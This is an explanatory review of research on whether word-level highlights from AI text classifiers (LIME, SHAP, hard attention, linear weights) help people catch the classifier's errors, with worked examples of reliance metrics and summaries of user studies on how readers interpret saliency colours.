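# Whether word highlights help people catch errors in AI text classifications

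## The task, and how error-catching is measured

Text classification means sorting texts into categories, such as positive or negative for product reviews, toxic or acceptable for online comments, and genuine or fake for hotel reviews. Software can propose the category, and in many settings a person then reads the text and makes the final decision. Question answering follows the same pattern when software picks one of several answers and a person confirms or replaces it.

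Some interfaces also highlight words or phrases that counted towards the AI's answer. The highlights are usually based on attributions, numbers that measure how much each word pushed the model towards or away from that answer.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked crowd workers to judge book reviews with an AI's help. The review stood on the left of the screen, with two buttons on the right for mostly positive and mostly negative. The AI's answer hovered above one of the buttons, and under the button stood its confidence, the model's stated probability that its answer is right. For one review the answer was "positive" at 62.7% confidence, and it was wrong. The interface had coloured the review's most positive sentence to match the positive button and, because the confidence was low, the most negative sentence to match the other button. (In this version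 one of the researchers had chosen the sentences by hand; in other versions software picked short phrases.)

Such highlights are meant to make a reader distrust the answer when the wrong words are marked, such as praise for a different book. One participant said that the AI, named Marvin in the interface, sometimes focused on the wrong points, and "This made me cautious when taking Marvin's advice." But highlights can also make errors easier to miss. Bansal and colleagues pointed out that if the interface had coloured only the positive opening of that review, a reader could easily have stopped there and missed the negative ending.

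### Acceptance and caught errors

A person accepts an AI answer when the person's final answer matches it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a paper on how people's view of their own competence affects their use of AI advice, uses the term "agreement fraction" for the share of all decisions that match the system's. Because this fraction counts accepted right and wrong answers together, it helps to separate R, the share of the AI's right answers that people accept, from W, the share of its wrong answers that they accept. Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance. The error-catching rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people reject, or 1 − W.

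R and W need to be read together, because someone who rejects every answer catches every error but also rejects every right answer. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), research on language models often measures the same two rates, one for desirable outputs and one for undesirable ones.

Researchers have not settled on terms for reliance on AI advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should, and found the measures still fragmented. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a person starts with the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches to it. This definition isolates the influence of the advice, but it requires people to commit to an answer before they see the advice. Twenty of the 22 reviewed experiments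 used that order, and four showed the task and the advice together (a few did both).

Bansal and colleagues showed the AI's answer along with the review, so they had no earlier answer from the reader to compare with. In this design, W includes people who would have made the same mistake alone, so a group working without the AI is needed for comparison. If 30% of unassisted readers mislabel the reviews that the AI mislabels, a W of 30% among assisted readers is no evidence that the AI misled anyone.

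Papers also differ in how they define reliance. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses "over-reliance" to mean that a person accepts more answers overall than the AI gets right, such as accepting 90% of the answers from an AI with 84% accuracy. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) considers only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagree, and defines reliance as the probability that the person then takes the AI's answer.

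Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. Schoeffer and colleagues use "complementarity" to mean that the two together are more accurate than the AI alone, which is a weaker requirement whenever unassisted people are more accurate than the AI.

### How accuracy depends on acceptance

With only two labels, a person who rejects a wrong answer is left with the right one. Let a be the AI's accuracy. A person can then end up right by accepting a right answer, which happens in a share a·R of all decisions, or by rejecting a wrong one, which happens in a share (1 − a)·(1 − W). Adding them gives

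team accuracy = a·R + (1 − a)·(1 − W)

Schoeffer and colleagues state the same identity as correct adherence plus correct overriding.

Now suppose highlights raise the acceptance of right answers by d and of wrong answers by e. Accuracy changes by a·d − (1 − a)·e, so the highlights help overall only if

a·d > (1 − a)·e

When an AI is right 84% of the time, a one-point gain in a team's accuracy on the cases the AI gets right offsets a loss of just over five points on the cases it gets wrong. When the AI is right 95% of the time, the same gain offsets a loss of nineteen points. So the more accurate the AI is, the more error-catching a team can lose before its average accuracy falls.

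In this example, which uses invented acceptance rates, 100 people each label 50 reviews, and the AI is right on 42 of them. The set size and the AI's accuracy match the review sets that Bansal and colleagues used. This makes 4,200 decisions where the AI is right and 800 where it is wrong. Without highlights, people accept 95% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. With highlights, they accept 97% and 60%. They therefore accept 84 more right answers but catch 80 fewer errors, a net gain of four correct decisions in 5,000. Accuracy rises from 87.8% to 87.9%, while the error-catching rate falls from 50% to 40%.

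The invented highlights made people worse at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones: the gap between R and W shrank from 45 points to 37. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would miss this and conclude that the highlights did nothing. Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If missing an AI error is c times as bad as rejecting a right answer, the condition for a net benefit becomes a·d > c·(1 − a)·e, and the highlights do net harm when c exceeds 1.05.

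Schoeffer and colleagues give a starker hypothetical. An AI is right 70% of the time, and people who cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones accept half of them, so they are right 50% of the time. Two explanations each raise people's accuracy to 60%. With the first, people accept only 30% of the AI's answers, all of them right, so they catch every error. With the second, they accept 90% and reject only right answers, so they catch no errors.

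Published figures are often enough to calculate the rates at which people accept the AI's correct answers (R) and its wrong answers (W). For a two-label task with AI accuracy a, team accuracy T and overall acceptance rate A, the share of all cases in which people accept a correct answer is aR = (T + A + a − 1)/2. Subtracting this from A gives the share in which they accept a wrong answer, and dividing that by 1 − a gives W.

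All of this breaks down with three or more labels, because rejecting a wrong answer no longer ensures a right one. Bansal and colleagues also ran a task with four-option questions from the American law school admission test, on which their model was right 65% of the time. A person who rightly rejects the model's answer there still has three options to choose from. The second term of the identity needs an extra factor s, the chance that someone who has rejected a wrong answer goes on to pick the right one:

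team accuracy = a·R + (1 − a)·(1 − W)·s

When someone rejects a wrong AI label, their chance s of then choosing the right one is 1 if there are two labels and one third if they guess among three remaining options. On 20 questions with seven AI errors, catching 30 percentage points more of the errors means about two extra catches, but less than one extra right answer for someone who guesses among three options. Bansal and colleagues noted the same difficulty in their experiments, because people who disagreed with the AI still had to be able to solve the task.

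### Why a far better AI hides the effect

Many earlier experiments seemed to show that explanations help. Bansal and colleagues collected eight results from studies in which explanations had made people working with an AI more accurate. When a paper contained several experiments, they used the sample in which the people's accuracy was closest to the AI's. Five of the eight results are below.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
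|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews, one study | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Fake hotel reviews, another study | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Nutrition prediction | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| House prices (average error, lower is better) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In every row, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. Results on loan defaults and the risk of low blood oxygen had the same order. For quiz bowl, a trivia contest, the original paper gave no exact figure for the AI on its study sample but described it as better than top trivia players. In all of these cases, the most accurate policy was to use the AI without a person.

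Gains of this sort require no skill at spotting errors. Schoeffer and colleagues work out what happens when people cannot tell right advice from wrong at all, so that R and W both equal the overall acceptance rate A. The identity then reduces to

team accuracy = (1 − a) + (2a − 1)·A

which rises with A whenever the AI is right more than half the time. Take the 87% AI from the hotel reviews and imagine people who accept its answers at random. If something persuades them to accept 80% instead of 50%, their accuracy jumps from 50% to about 72%. Their error-catching rate falls from 50% to 20%.

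The 74.6% accuracy reported for that study is therefore a very weak measure of how many AI errors people caught. A group would score 74.6% if it caught none of the AI's mistakes and accepted about 86% of its right answers, or if it caught every mistake and accepted only 71% of the right answers.

Matching an AI's accuracy to that of unassisted people makes it easier to tell whether people are catching its errors. Bansal and colleagues first measured how well unassisted people did on their review tasks, 87% on beer reviews and 85% on book reviews, and then picked 50 unambiguous reviews of each kind on which the AI was right 84% of the time. Someone who always copied the AI would score 84%, no better than an ordinary reader working alone, and would miss the bonus paid for accuracy above 90%. Even with matching, accepting more of the AI's advice can raise accuracy when people start out rejecting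 too much of it. But Schoeffer and colleagues prove that people who cannot tell right advice from wrong have an expected accuracy no higher than the AI's. A team that reliably beats both the AI and unassisted people must therefore have some ability to tell right advice from wrong.

A very accurate AI also makes it harder to see how well people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If an AI has accuracy a on a two-label task, a person who accepts less than a 2a − 1 share of its answers cannot beat its accuracy, however well they choose which ones to reject. That minimum share is 68% for an AI that is 84% accurate and 90% for one that is 95% accurate.

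Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that people and AI can help each other. If both get the same eight reviews wrong, neither can correct the other, while a much less accurate partner can be valuable if its mistakes are independent. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this. They chose matched accuracy because complementary performance is easier to observe there, and argued that explanations that don't help under those conditions are even less likely to help when one partner is much more accurate than the other. This seems a sound test design, but it means that the acceptance rates come from a set in which one in six AI answers was wrong. People who see errors much less often may behave differently.

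### Confidence as the fair comparison

Matching determines which reviews to use, but the study also needs a comparison group. If that group works without any AI, the measured effect of the highlights includes the effect of seeing the AI's answer. If the group sees the answer but not the AI's confidence, the measured effect includes any warning about doubtful answers that a confidence score alone could have given. In the confidence-only baseline, people see the AI's answer and its confidence but no highlights, so any difference from it is due to the highlights.

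Bansal and colleagues give two reasons for showing people the model's confidence. Most models already produce confidence scores, which in practice track how likely the model is to err, and earlier research had found that showing people the uncertainty of a prediction can improve their decisions. Their model, a classifier based on the 2019 language model RoBERTa, was accurate but poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities did not match how often it was right. Before showing the scores, they corrected this with a statistical adjustment on separate validation data. After such a correction, about 63 in 100 answers at 62.7% confidence should be right.

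In each of the study's two sets of 50 reviews, seven of the AI's eight errors fell in the half where its confidence was below the median. A person who sees only the confidence score can therefore already tell which 25 reviews deserve a careful read. Highlights could still help that person find the seven errors among those 25 and catch the one error in the confident half, where the displayed score is misleading. In the experiment, highlights made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, both right and wrong, and did not significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence alone.

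A weak comparison can make almost any explanation look good. Bansal and colleagues mention a 2005 experiment on recommending books that probably did achieve complementary performance. However, it didn't compare its explanations with simpler aids, such as the book's title or the system's rating, so it is unclear whether the explanations were responsible.

### What a highlight could add at best

Decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, sets a stricter standard than comparing averages. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that researchers may call participants' decisions biased only if the participants had enough information to work out the best decision. They judged that 10 of 39 studies claiming to find flawed decisions with AI help met this condition in at least one version of the experiment.

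Hullman and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary experiment on booking flights. An AI predicts whether each flight will be delayed, and some participants also see which features drove the prediction. Those participants follow wrong predictions more often, and the experimenters conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. Hullman and colleagues object that nobody told the participants how often flights are delayed, or whether the AI's confidence already took its own prediction into account. Without this information, even a perfectly rational participant could not work out whether to trust a given prediction. They add that researchers should judge a decision by the information available at the time, so taking an umbrella because the forecast makes it the better bet is not an error, even if the day stays dry.

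The objection is weaker for text than for flights, because a careful reader of an unambiguous review can see when the AI is wrong. It still limits what a rise in W can prove. People who accept more wrong answers catch fewer errors, which matters to whoever depends on them, but they may still have been reasonable to rely on an AI that is usually right.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) applies the theory directly to explanations. It starts from the result that an ideal reader learns nothing new from a highlight. Such a reader already has the text and the model's answer, from which software computes the highlight, and knows how texts and answers relate to the truth. The proof uses the statistician David Blackwell's theorem that a signal derived from another signal can never be worth more than the original. Anyone who offers highlights is therefore assuming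 that readers fall short of this ideal.

Word highlights can help people catch errors in two ways. For people who skim, highlights may point to the sentence that matters, with less effort than a full reading. People who take in the text but decide badly may use the marked words to better estimate whether the AI's answer is right. Guo and colleagues model both kinds of reader. In both cases, highlights only help people make better use of information already on the screen, which limits how much they can help.

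Guo and colleagues propose three measures of an explanation's value. Suppose, in an invented example, that half of a set of reviews are positive and the text always makes clear which ones. Someone who ignores the text is right 50% of the time and an ideal reader 100%, so an explanation could add at most 50 points. This is the theoretic value. If people without highlights already reach 84%, with mistakes spread evenly over both labels, the remaining 16 points are the human-complementary value. The behavioural value is the accuracy people reach with highlights in an experiment minus their accuracy without them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also defines the value of a signal by its best possible use, and notes that people may misinterpret, overweight or underweight it.

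*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures how much information an AI's predictions add to human decisions, and how much human decisions add to the predictions. Complementary performance depends on the second quantity, which equal accuracy scores do not show.

Guo and colleagues re-analysed Bansal and colleagues' review data and found that highlights carried almost no information about the true label beyond what people's own decisions contained. The only exception was one-answer highlights, which mark words only for the answer the AI recommends, on book reviews. The measured effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of one. Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted this before the experiment, using a pilot with people who saw no highlights. On fake hotel reviews, where people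 alone do little better than chance, highlights raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlights on randomly chosen words raised it by 7, so a gain in accuracy is weak evidence that readers learnt something from the marked words.

Both re-analyses score a decision only as right or wrong, so the behavioural value can be near zero even when people accept more right answers and catch fewer errors, as in the invented example above. The framework also allows scoring that penalises a missed error more than a needless rejection. Where the proper penalties are unclear, Guo and colleagues suggest computing the theoretic value under a range of them and reporting the worst case.

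## How the highlighted words are chosen and read

Highlighting software usually computes a numerical attribution for each word, then applies a display rule to turn the attributions into marks on the screen. The rule might colour the five words with the highest attributions, colour every word above a cutoff, or shade each word in proportion to its attribution. The experiments on error-catching took their highlights from several sources, and what a reader can learn from a highlight depends on its source.

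### Weights of a linear classifier

A linear classifier learns a number, called a weight, for each word in its vocabulary. To classify a text, it adds up the weights of the words in that text, plus a constant called the bias, and converts the sum into a probability with a fixed formula. Such models are old and need little computing power, and they still do well on easy tasks. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, fitted one for each of five categories of Amazon products, using 200,000 reviews per category, half with one star and half with five. On 10,000 unseen reviews per category, every classifier reached an F1 score (a measure lowered by both misses and false alarms) of at least 0.90.

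Suppose a linear classifier classifies this invented beer review: "The aroma is wonderful and the label is beautiful, but I poured it out." Its weights are +1.4 for "wonderful", +1.1 for "beautiful", −0.2 for "out" and 0 for every other word in the review, and its bias is −0.3. Positive weights push towards the answer "positive".

score = 1.4 + 1.1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 2.0

probability of "positive" = 1 / (1 + e^(−2.0)) = 0.88

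So the model's answer is "positive" at 88% confidence, and it's wrong, since people don't pour away beer they enjoyed.

The attributions here are the weights, and deleting words confirms them. Without "wonderful", the score drops to 0.6 and the probability to 0.65. Without "beautiful", the probability is 0.71. Deleting "out" raises the probability to 0.90, and deleting "poured" changes nothing.

An interface that marks the words supporting the AI's answer will colour "wonderful" and "beautiful", which in most reviews would be good reasons to call the review positive. It will leave the clause that shows the error unmarked. The word "out" pulled slightly toward a negative answer, but an interface that highlights evidence for only the AI's answer would not normally show this. Even an interface that also marked evidence for the rival answer would colour "out" only faintly and leave "poured" unmarked.

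The example is simpler than most real classifiers in one respect. Qu and colleagues, like many others, multiplied each weight by the word's TF-IDF value, which is larger when the word is frequent in the text being classified and rare in other texts. A word's attribution therefore varies from review to review, even though its weight stays the same.

### Deleting words and re-running the model

Because neural networks have no single weight per word to look up, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which only requires running the model on new texts. LIME fits a small linear model to imitate the original model on texts similar to the one being explained, and uses the small model's weights as attributions.

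The software makes many copies of the text, each with a random number of randomly chosen words removed. It runs the original model on every copy and records the probability. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the full text and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. The beer review has twelve distinct words. With cosine distance, which Ribeiro and colleagues suggest for text, and a σ of 0.25, a copy that keeps nine of the twelve has a weight of 0.75, and a copy that keeps three has a weight of 0.02. The software then fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which words are present, with errors on the heavily weighted copies counting most.

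Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number of words in the small model at K so that a person could understand it. One procedure chose the K words, and another then set their weights. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), LIME's default implementation uses weighted ridge regression, which fits all the words at once and shrinks their weights towards zero.

Only three words in the beer review affect the score, so only eight combinations of them matter. If all eight count equally, the best linear fit gives "wonderful" a weight of 0.28, "beautiful" 0.21 and "out" −0.04. The presence of "wonderful" therefore raises the probability of "positive" by 28 percentage points on average. For the full review, the linear fit gives a probability of 0.90 and the classifier gives 0.88. They differ because the formula that converts scores to probabilities is not linear. An interface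 that used LIME would highlight the same two words as before.

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) proves that when the model is linear, LIME's number for a word is roughly the word's weight times its TF-IDF value, up to a constant. LIME therefore recovers the right attributions in a case where they are already known. Neural networks have no known attributions to compare with.

LIME's copies are random, so two runs on the same text can give different numbers, and a word close to the display cutoff may be marked in one run and unmarked in the next. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in the fitted numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the model behaves in a strongly non-linear way even close to the text, no small linear model will imitate it well. They noted that software can measure how good the imitation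 is and show this to the user.

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) also compares the model's output with and without each word, but it averages the differences using a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. It starts from an empty text, adds the words one at a time, and records how much each addition changes the probability. A word's attribution is its average change over all possible orders. For the beer review, "wonderful" adds 32 points if it comes first and 24 if it comes last, and its average over all the orders is 28. "Beautiful" averages 21 and "out" averages −4. The three attributions add up to the full rise in probability from 0.43 for an empty text to 0.88. Long texts have too many orders to try them all, so software estimates the averages from a sample.

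### Hard attention

LIME and SHAP explain a model after it has been trained, but researchers can also build the highlights into the model. In "hard attention", one neural network assigns each word a 1 or a 0, and another makes the prediction from the words marked 1, which are then highlighted.

Training such a pair to predict well from few marked words can leave some attacks unmarked, which is a drawback for content moderation. If a comment contains two insults and either is enough to classify it as an attack, the pair does best in training by marking only one. In the test material that Carton, Mei and Resnick used in *Extractive Adversarial Networks* (2018), 29% of the attacking comments contained more than one attack. They argued that a partial highlight makes it harder for a moderator to judge the whole comment, and that a poster who sees only one insult marked might infer that the other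 was acceptable.

Their remedy was to train a third network on the words left unmarked. This network tries to detect the attack from the leftovers, and the marking network pays a penalty whenever the leftovers contain any useful information. The marking network minimises the sum of four terms:

- the squared error of the prediction from the marked words
- a charge for every marked word
- a charge for every switch between marked and unmarked text, which favours whole phrases over scattered words
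- the squared difference between the third network's output on the unmarked words and its output on an empty text

The last term is new, and it is smallest when the unmarked text gives no hint of an attack. The third network could have detected attacks just by spotting gaps in the text, since a gap is a sign that something was worth marking. To prevent this, Carton and colleagues swapped the pattern of gaps between attacking and harmless comments in half of the cases during training.

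They also changed the model's output for an empty text to 0.05. Without this change, such a network starts out at about 0.5, which would mean a comment with no evidence in it had a 50% chance of being an attack.

The training data were roughly 100,000 comments by Wikipedia editors, which crowd workers had labelled for personal attacks. For the test, 40 undergraduates marked the attacking passages in 1,089 comments. About four students marked each comment, and a majority vote decided whether each word counted as part of an attack. Part of this set was used for tuning, and the figures below are for 540 comments held back for the final comparison.

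| Source of highlights | Marked words that students also marked | Students' words that the method marked | Students' passages marked at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier's weights | 62% | 12% | 70% |
| LIME on a neural network | 29% | 39% | 96% |
| Hard attention, original form | 38% | 52% | 83% |
| Hard attention, output for empty text set to 0.05 | 48% | 49% | 86% |
| The same, with the third network | 48% | 58% | 87% |
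| An average student, against the other students | 62% | 57% | 69% |

The linear weights marked little besides unmistakable insult words. They marked at least one word in 70% of the passages but missed almost nine in ten of the words the students had marked. LIME marked words in nearly every passage, but the students had left most of those words unmarked. Adding the third network raised the share of the students' words that the model found from 49% to 58% without lowering precision, which Carton and colleagues called a modest improvement. Even without that network, 65% of the separate phrases the model marked were unnecessary for an accurate prediction.

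The models differed far less in accuracy. The linear classifier labeled 94% of comments correctly, and the neural networks with LIME or hard attention labeled 95% correctly. Two tools can therefore be about equally accurate but show a moderator very different highlights.

The table shows how closely software and students agreed on which words are an attack. Such agreement makes a highlight look sensible, but doesn't necessarily mean it helps a person judge the answer. The students also disagreed a good deal with one another. Carton and colleagues warned that highlights might inspire too much confidence in a model's predictions, and later tested highlights on people judging toxic comments.

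### Matching words and hand-picked spans

Software that answers questions by searching a collection of texts can also take its highlights from the search. A simple search engine ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight than common ones. The interface can then mark the shared words in both the question and the passage. Quiz bowl experiments used matches of this kind.

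For example, the answer to the question "Which scientist shared a Nobel Prize with her husband and later won a second one alone?" is Marie Curie. But a passage about her daughter, Irène Joliot-Curie, might mention that she shared the 1935 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with her husband. "Shared", "Nobel Prize" and "her husband" all match, so they are highlighted. "Later won a second one alone", which rules out the daughter, matches nothing in the passage and is not highlighted. As with the beer review, the evidence against the wrong answer is in the unmarked words.

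When word overlap alone decides the answer, the matching words show exactly why it ranked first. If a neural network chooses among the passages that the search found, the matching words explain only why the search returned a passage.

A human expert can also choose the words, as one of the researchers did for some of the book and beer reviews in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. The expert reads the text and marks the passages that best support a given label, without using attributions. In the beer review, an expert would mark "I poured it out" as support for the negative label. Such marks can be better evidence about the text than anything computed from the model, but they don't show how the model reached its answer. Experimenters use them to see how much highlights could help when they are well chosen.

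### What the marked words leave out

All the automatic methods measure which words changed the model's score, but not whether the model accounted for everything that mattered. A model can respond to the right words and still miss what the text means.

Whether a highlight exposes an error depends on the kind of error. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that for one post the classifier had relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are parts of the message header. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. Readers can see that these are bad reasons without reading the post, but the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem.

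In the beer review, the model's reasons are good, but its answer is wrong because it gave no weight to "poured it out." A reader could in principle infer this from the missing highlight, but anyone who has noticed the clause already knows that the answer is wrong. To help a skimming reader, the highlights would have to draw attention to the clause, and they draw it away instead.

Ribeiro and colleagues mainly wanted to help people judge whole models. In their experiments, non-experts using LIME could pick which of two classifiers would do better on new data. Checking a single answer is harder, because a generally sound model still makes mistakes, and its highlights on those mistakes can look as sensible as the highlights on its correct answers.

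Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined SHAP attributions for a toxicity classifier's false alarms and misses. They trained RoBERTa, the 2019 language model that Bansal and colleagues also used, on 20,000 comments from news websites and tested it on 4,000 others. It was 94% accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would have been 92% accurate, because 92% of the test comments were harmless. The model wrongly flagged 118 harmless comments and missed 120 of the 316 toxic ones.

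On correctly flagged comments, SHAP gave the most weight to a few explicit insults. On harmless comments that the model had flagged, it sometimes concentrated on a single trigger, such as a swear word or a political term, that was not abusive in context. One such comment was a sarcastic remark about a politician looking down on the "deplorable masses". The comments the model missed tended to be indirect or rhetorical, with no single word that made them hostile, and Dhara and Sheth describe their attributions as weak and spread thin.

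This suggests that highlights could help more with false alarms than with misses. A moderator who sees that a flag rests on one swear word may need only a glance at the sentence to overrule it, but when the model has missed a veiled insult, there is no obvious word to highlight. The evidence is thin, though, because Dhara and Sheth discuss selected examples without counting how often each pattern occurs, and they had no moderators use the highlights.

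They also applied Integrated Gradients, which starts from a blank input, moves in small steps to the real text, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each word at each step. For a comment that the model correctly classified as harmless with 99.7% probability, the highest-scoring words included "away", "war", "to" and "http". A reader who took these words as the model's reasons might well reject a correct answer.

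### How important a marked word looks

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether readers understand exactly what the colours encode, as we have assumed so far. They showed 50 crowd workers 150 short sentences from online reviews, with each word shaded red to some degree, and told them that the shading indicated how much the word mattered to a model that judges sentiment. For one word per sentence they asked, "How important (1-7) do you think the word 'X' was to the model?"

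Schuff and colleagues chose the shades at random, without an AI model, and drew a new set for each participant so that no word was systematically darker than another. If people had read the colours at face value, their ratings would have depended only on the colour. The researchers collected 7,500 ratings and fitted a statistical model that estimates a separate curve for each possible influence, such as word length, and accounts for some people giving higher ratings than others.

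Colour had by far the strongest effect on ratings, so people did roughly understand the display. But Schuff and colleagues also found that ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. They suspect the rise comes from the larger patch of colour behind longer words. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. The proposed reason is that longer sentences show a wider range of shades, which leaves readers less sure that any one shade is the maximum.

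A word's place in its sentence made no detectable difference to ratings in this English study (p = 0.79), but ratings drifted upwards as people worked through the 150 sentences. A second study, with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and the order of sentences. It also found effects of capital letters and of a word's place in its sentence.

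A third study replaced the random shades with Integrated Gradients attributions from a real sentiment model. Its 60 participants gave 9,000 ratings across three kinds of display. With the ordinary colours, word length still distorted the ratings, but sentence length and order no longer had a significant effect. Of these distortions, only word length appeared in all three studies.

People's own opinions also influenced their ratings. In the English study with random shades, words with strongly positive or negative meanings got higher ratings than neutral words of the same colour. Schuff and colleagues think that people partly judged what mattered to themselves, which is easier than judging what mattered to the model. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 and was unsure why the end of a sentence would be important. Others tried to explain shades that had been chosen at random. One wrote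 of a surname with almost no colour, "It probably didn't even notice the last name."

In the beer review, readers would probably see "wonderful" and "beautiful" as more important than their colours warrant, because both are strongly positive and close to the length at which ratings peaked. They would probably underrate "out" even if the interface shaded it, because it has only three letters and a neutral meaning.

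In the third study, Schuff and colleagues tested two corrections. One replaced the colours with bars drawn in a separate area, so that longer words did not get larger marks, and the effect of word length disappeared. The other adjusted the shades to cancel the distortions that their statistical model predicted. This removed the drift over the session but introduced a new distortion by word length. Neither correction helped with most of the other influences, and people still judged a word by how its colour ranked within the sentence.

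All these results are about what people think mattered to the model. No participant had to accept or reject an answer, so the studies can't show how many errors people would miss because a long word looked more important than it was.

### The effect of neighbouring words

Shading each word separately also causes problems when words belong together. If a fact-checking model has a high attribution for "New" and a low one for "York", a reader has to decide what that means for "New York". Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, asked 100 crowd workers the same 1-to-7 question, using 150 Wikipedia sentences and a supposed fact-checking model. The shades were random for 64 of the workers and came from SHAP values for a real model for the other 36.

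The colour of a neighbouring word affected how important people rated a word, and the direction of the effect depended on whether the two words formed a phrase. When shades were assigned at random, a darker word on the left made a moderately coloured word look more important if the two belonged together, as in "New York". If the two were unrelated, a darker neighbour on either side made the word look less important, and a paler neighbour made it look more important.

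With SHAP values, the left and right neighbours again had different effects, but within a phrase the right-hand word now mattered. Ratings of faintly coloured words moved towards that word's shade, and ratings of moderately coloured words moved away from it. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that this is because SHAP values of adjacent words depend on one another, while random shades do not. They describe the study as proof that such effects exist in one common setting, with English text and lay readers, and don't claim a general rule.

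The study also repeated the earlier tests on new material. Word length, capital letters and sentence order again affected the ratings, with both random and SHAP shades. Sentence length and a word's position in its sentence had no significant effect in the experiment with random shades. Word length is therefore the best-supported distortion, while the effects of sentence length and word position depend on the text and the task.

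If the effect for unrelated words carries over to reviews, a darkly highlighted "wonderful" after an unhighlighted "is" would look more important than its colour indicates. Highlighting whole phrases instead of single words might avoid some of this. Jacovi and colleagues question whether attributions should be given word by word at all.

### Words that point the unexpected way

Readers can also see a highlight correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In the classifiers that Qu and colleagues trained, "problems" counted towards a positive review and "fit" towards a negative one, and both associations held up on new reviews. Satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems", while customers mention fit when a car part doesn't fit and rarely when it does. "Minutes" was a good sign in reviews of car products, which people praised for installing in minutes, and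 a bad sign in reviews of pet supplies, where people complained of products breaking within minutes.

Qu and colleagues ran an experiment with 300 people with online shopping experience. Each saw four words that predict sentiment in an unexpected way or have no obvious sentiment, and decided whether each word pointed to a positive or a negative review and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The correct answer to the second question was always yes, because leaving any of the words out made the classifiers significantly worse. A group of 50 relied only on intuition. They got the direction right for 50% of the words and both answers right for 25%, as expected from guessing.

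The researchers chose the words because they were puzzling, so the 50% is not an estimate of how often highlights in general confuse people. Participants also did not see the words highlighted in a review. Someone who saw "problems" highlighted in "no problems so far" would have a much better chance of working out why it supports a positive answer.

Strange highlights are hard to use for catching errors. "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier and "problems" in the review classifier look equally senseless, but "posting" was an accident of one dataset, while "problems" reflects how customers write. A reader who distrusts both will catch some errors but also reject some correct answers. Telling the two cases apart requires knowledge of the training data, which the highlights don't provide.

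The other five groups got some of that knowledge. One saw a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word, another saw 25 reviews of each kind, and another saw common phrases in which the word occurs. The last two saw the pie chart together with either the reviews or the phrases. The full reviews alone took people longer and did not significantly improve their judgements of direction. The pie chart alone significantly improved those judgements, but people who saw it were no more likely than the group without help to give valid examples of how the word would be used, and they did not find it more helpful or trustworthy. Qu and colleagues warn that figures of this kind may persuade people that a model is doing the right thing without their understanding why. Combining the chart with reviews or phrases worked best, although no group became significantly more confident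 in its answers.

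## Sentiment reviews: more acceptance of right and wrong answers

To see what highlights do to people's decisions, Bansal and colleagues had crowd workers judge beer and book reviews with and without them.

### The pilot and the main experiment

They began with a pilot on beer reviews. A logistic regression classifier, which is a linear classifier like the one in the earlier worked example, proposed an answer for each of 50 reviews. One group of 50 crowd workers saw only its answer and confidence. Another group of 50 also saw one-answer highlights, which marked the words whose weights counted most towards the proposed answer. (A third group saw highlights for both labels.)

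Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people with one-answer highlights did slightly better than the confidence-only group when the AI was right, and worse when it was wrong. Some workers found the highlights confusing because the marked words seemed unrelated to how the model behaved, and asked for better ones.

For the main study, Bansal and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with RoBERTa, trained separately on beer and on book reviews, and computed the highlights with LIME. Human judges consistently ranked this pairing highest of the several combinations of model and highlighting method the researchers tried. Based on the pilot, the researchers expected one-answer highlights to do about as well as confidence alone.

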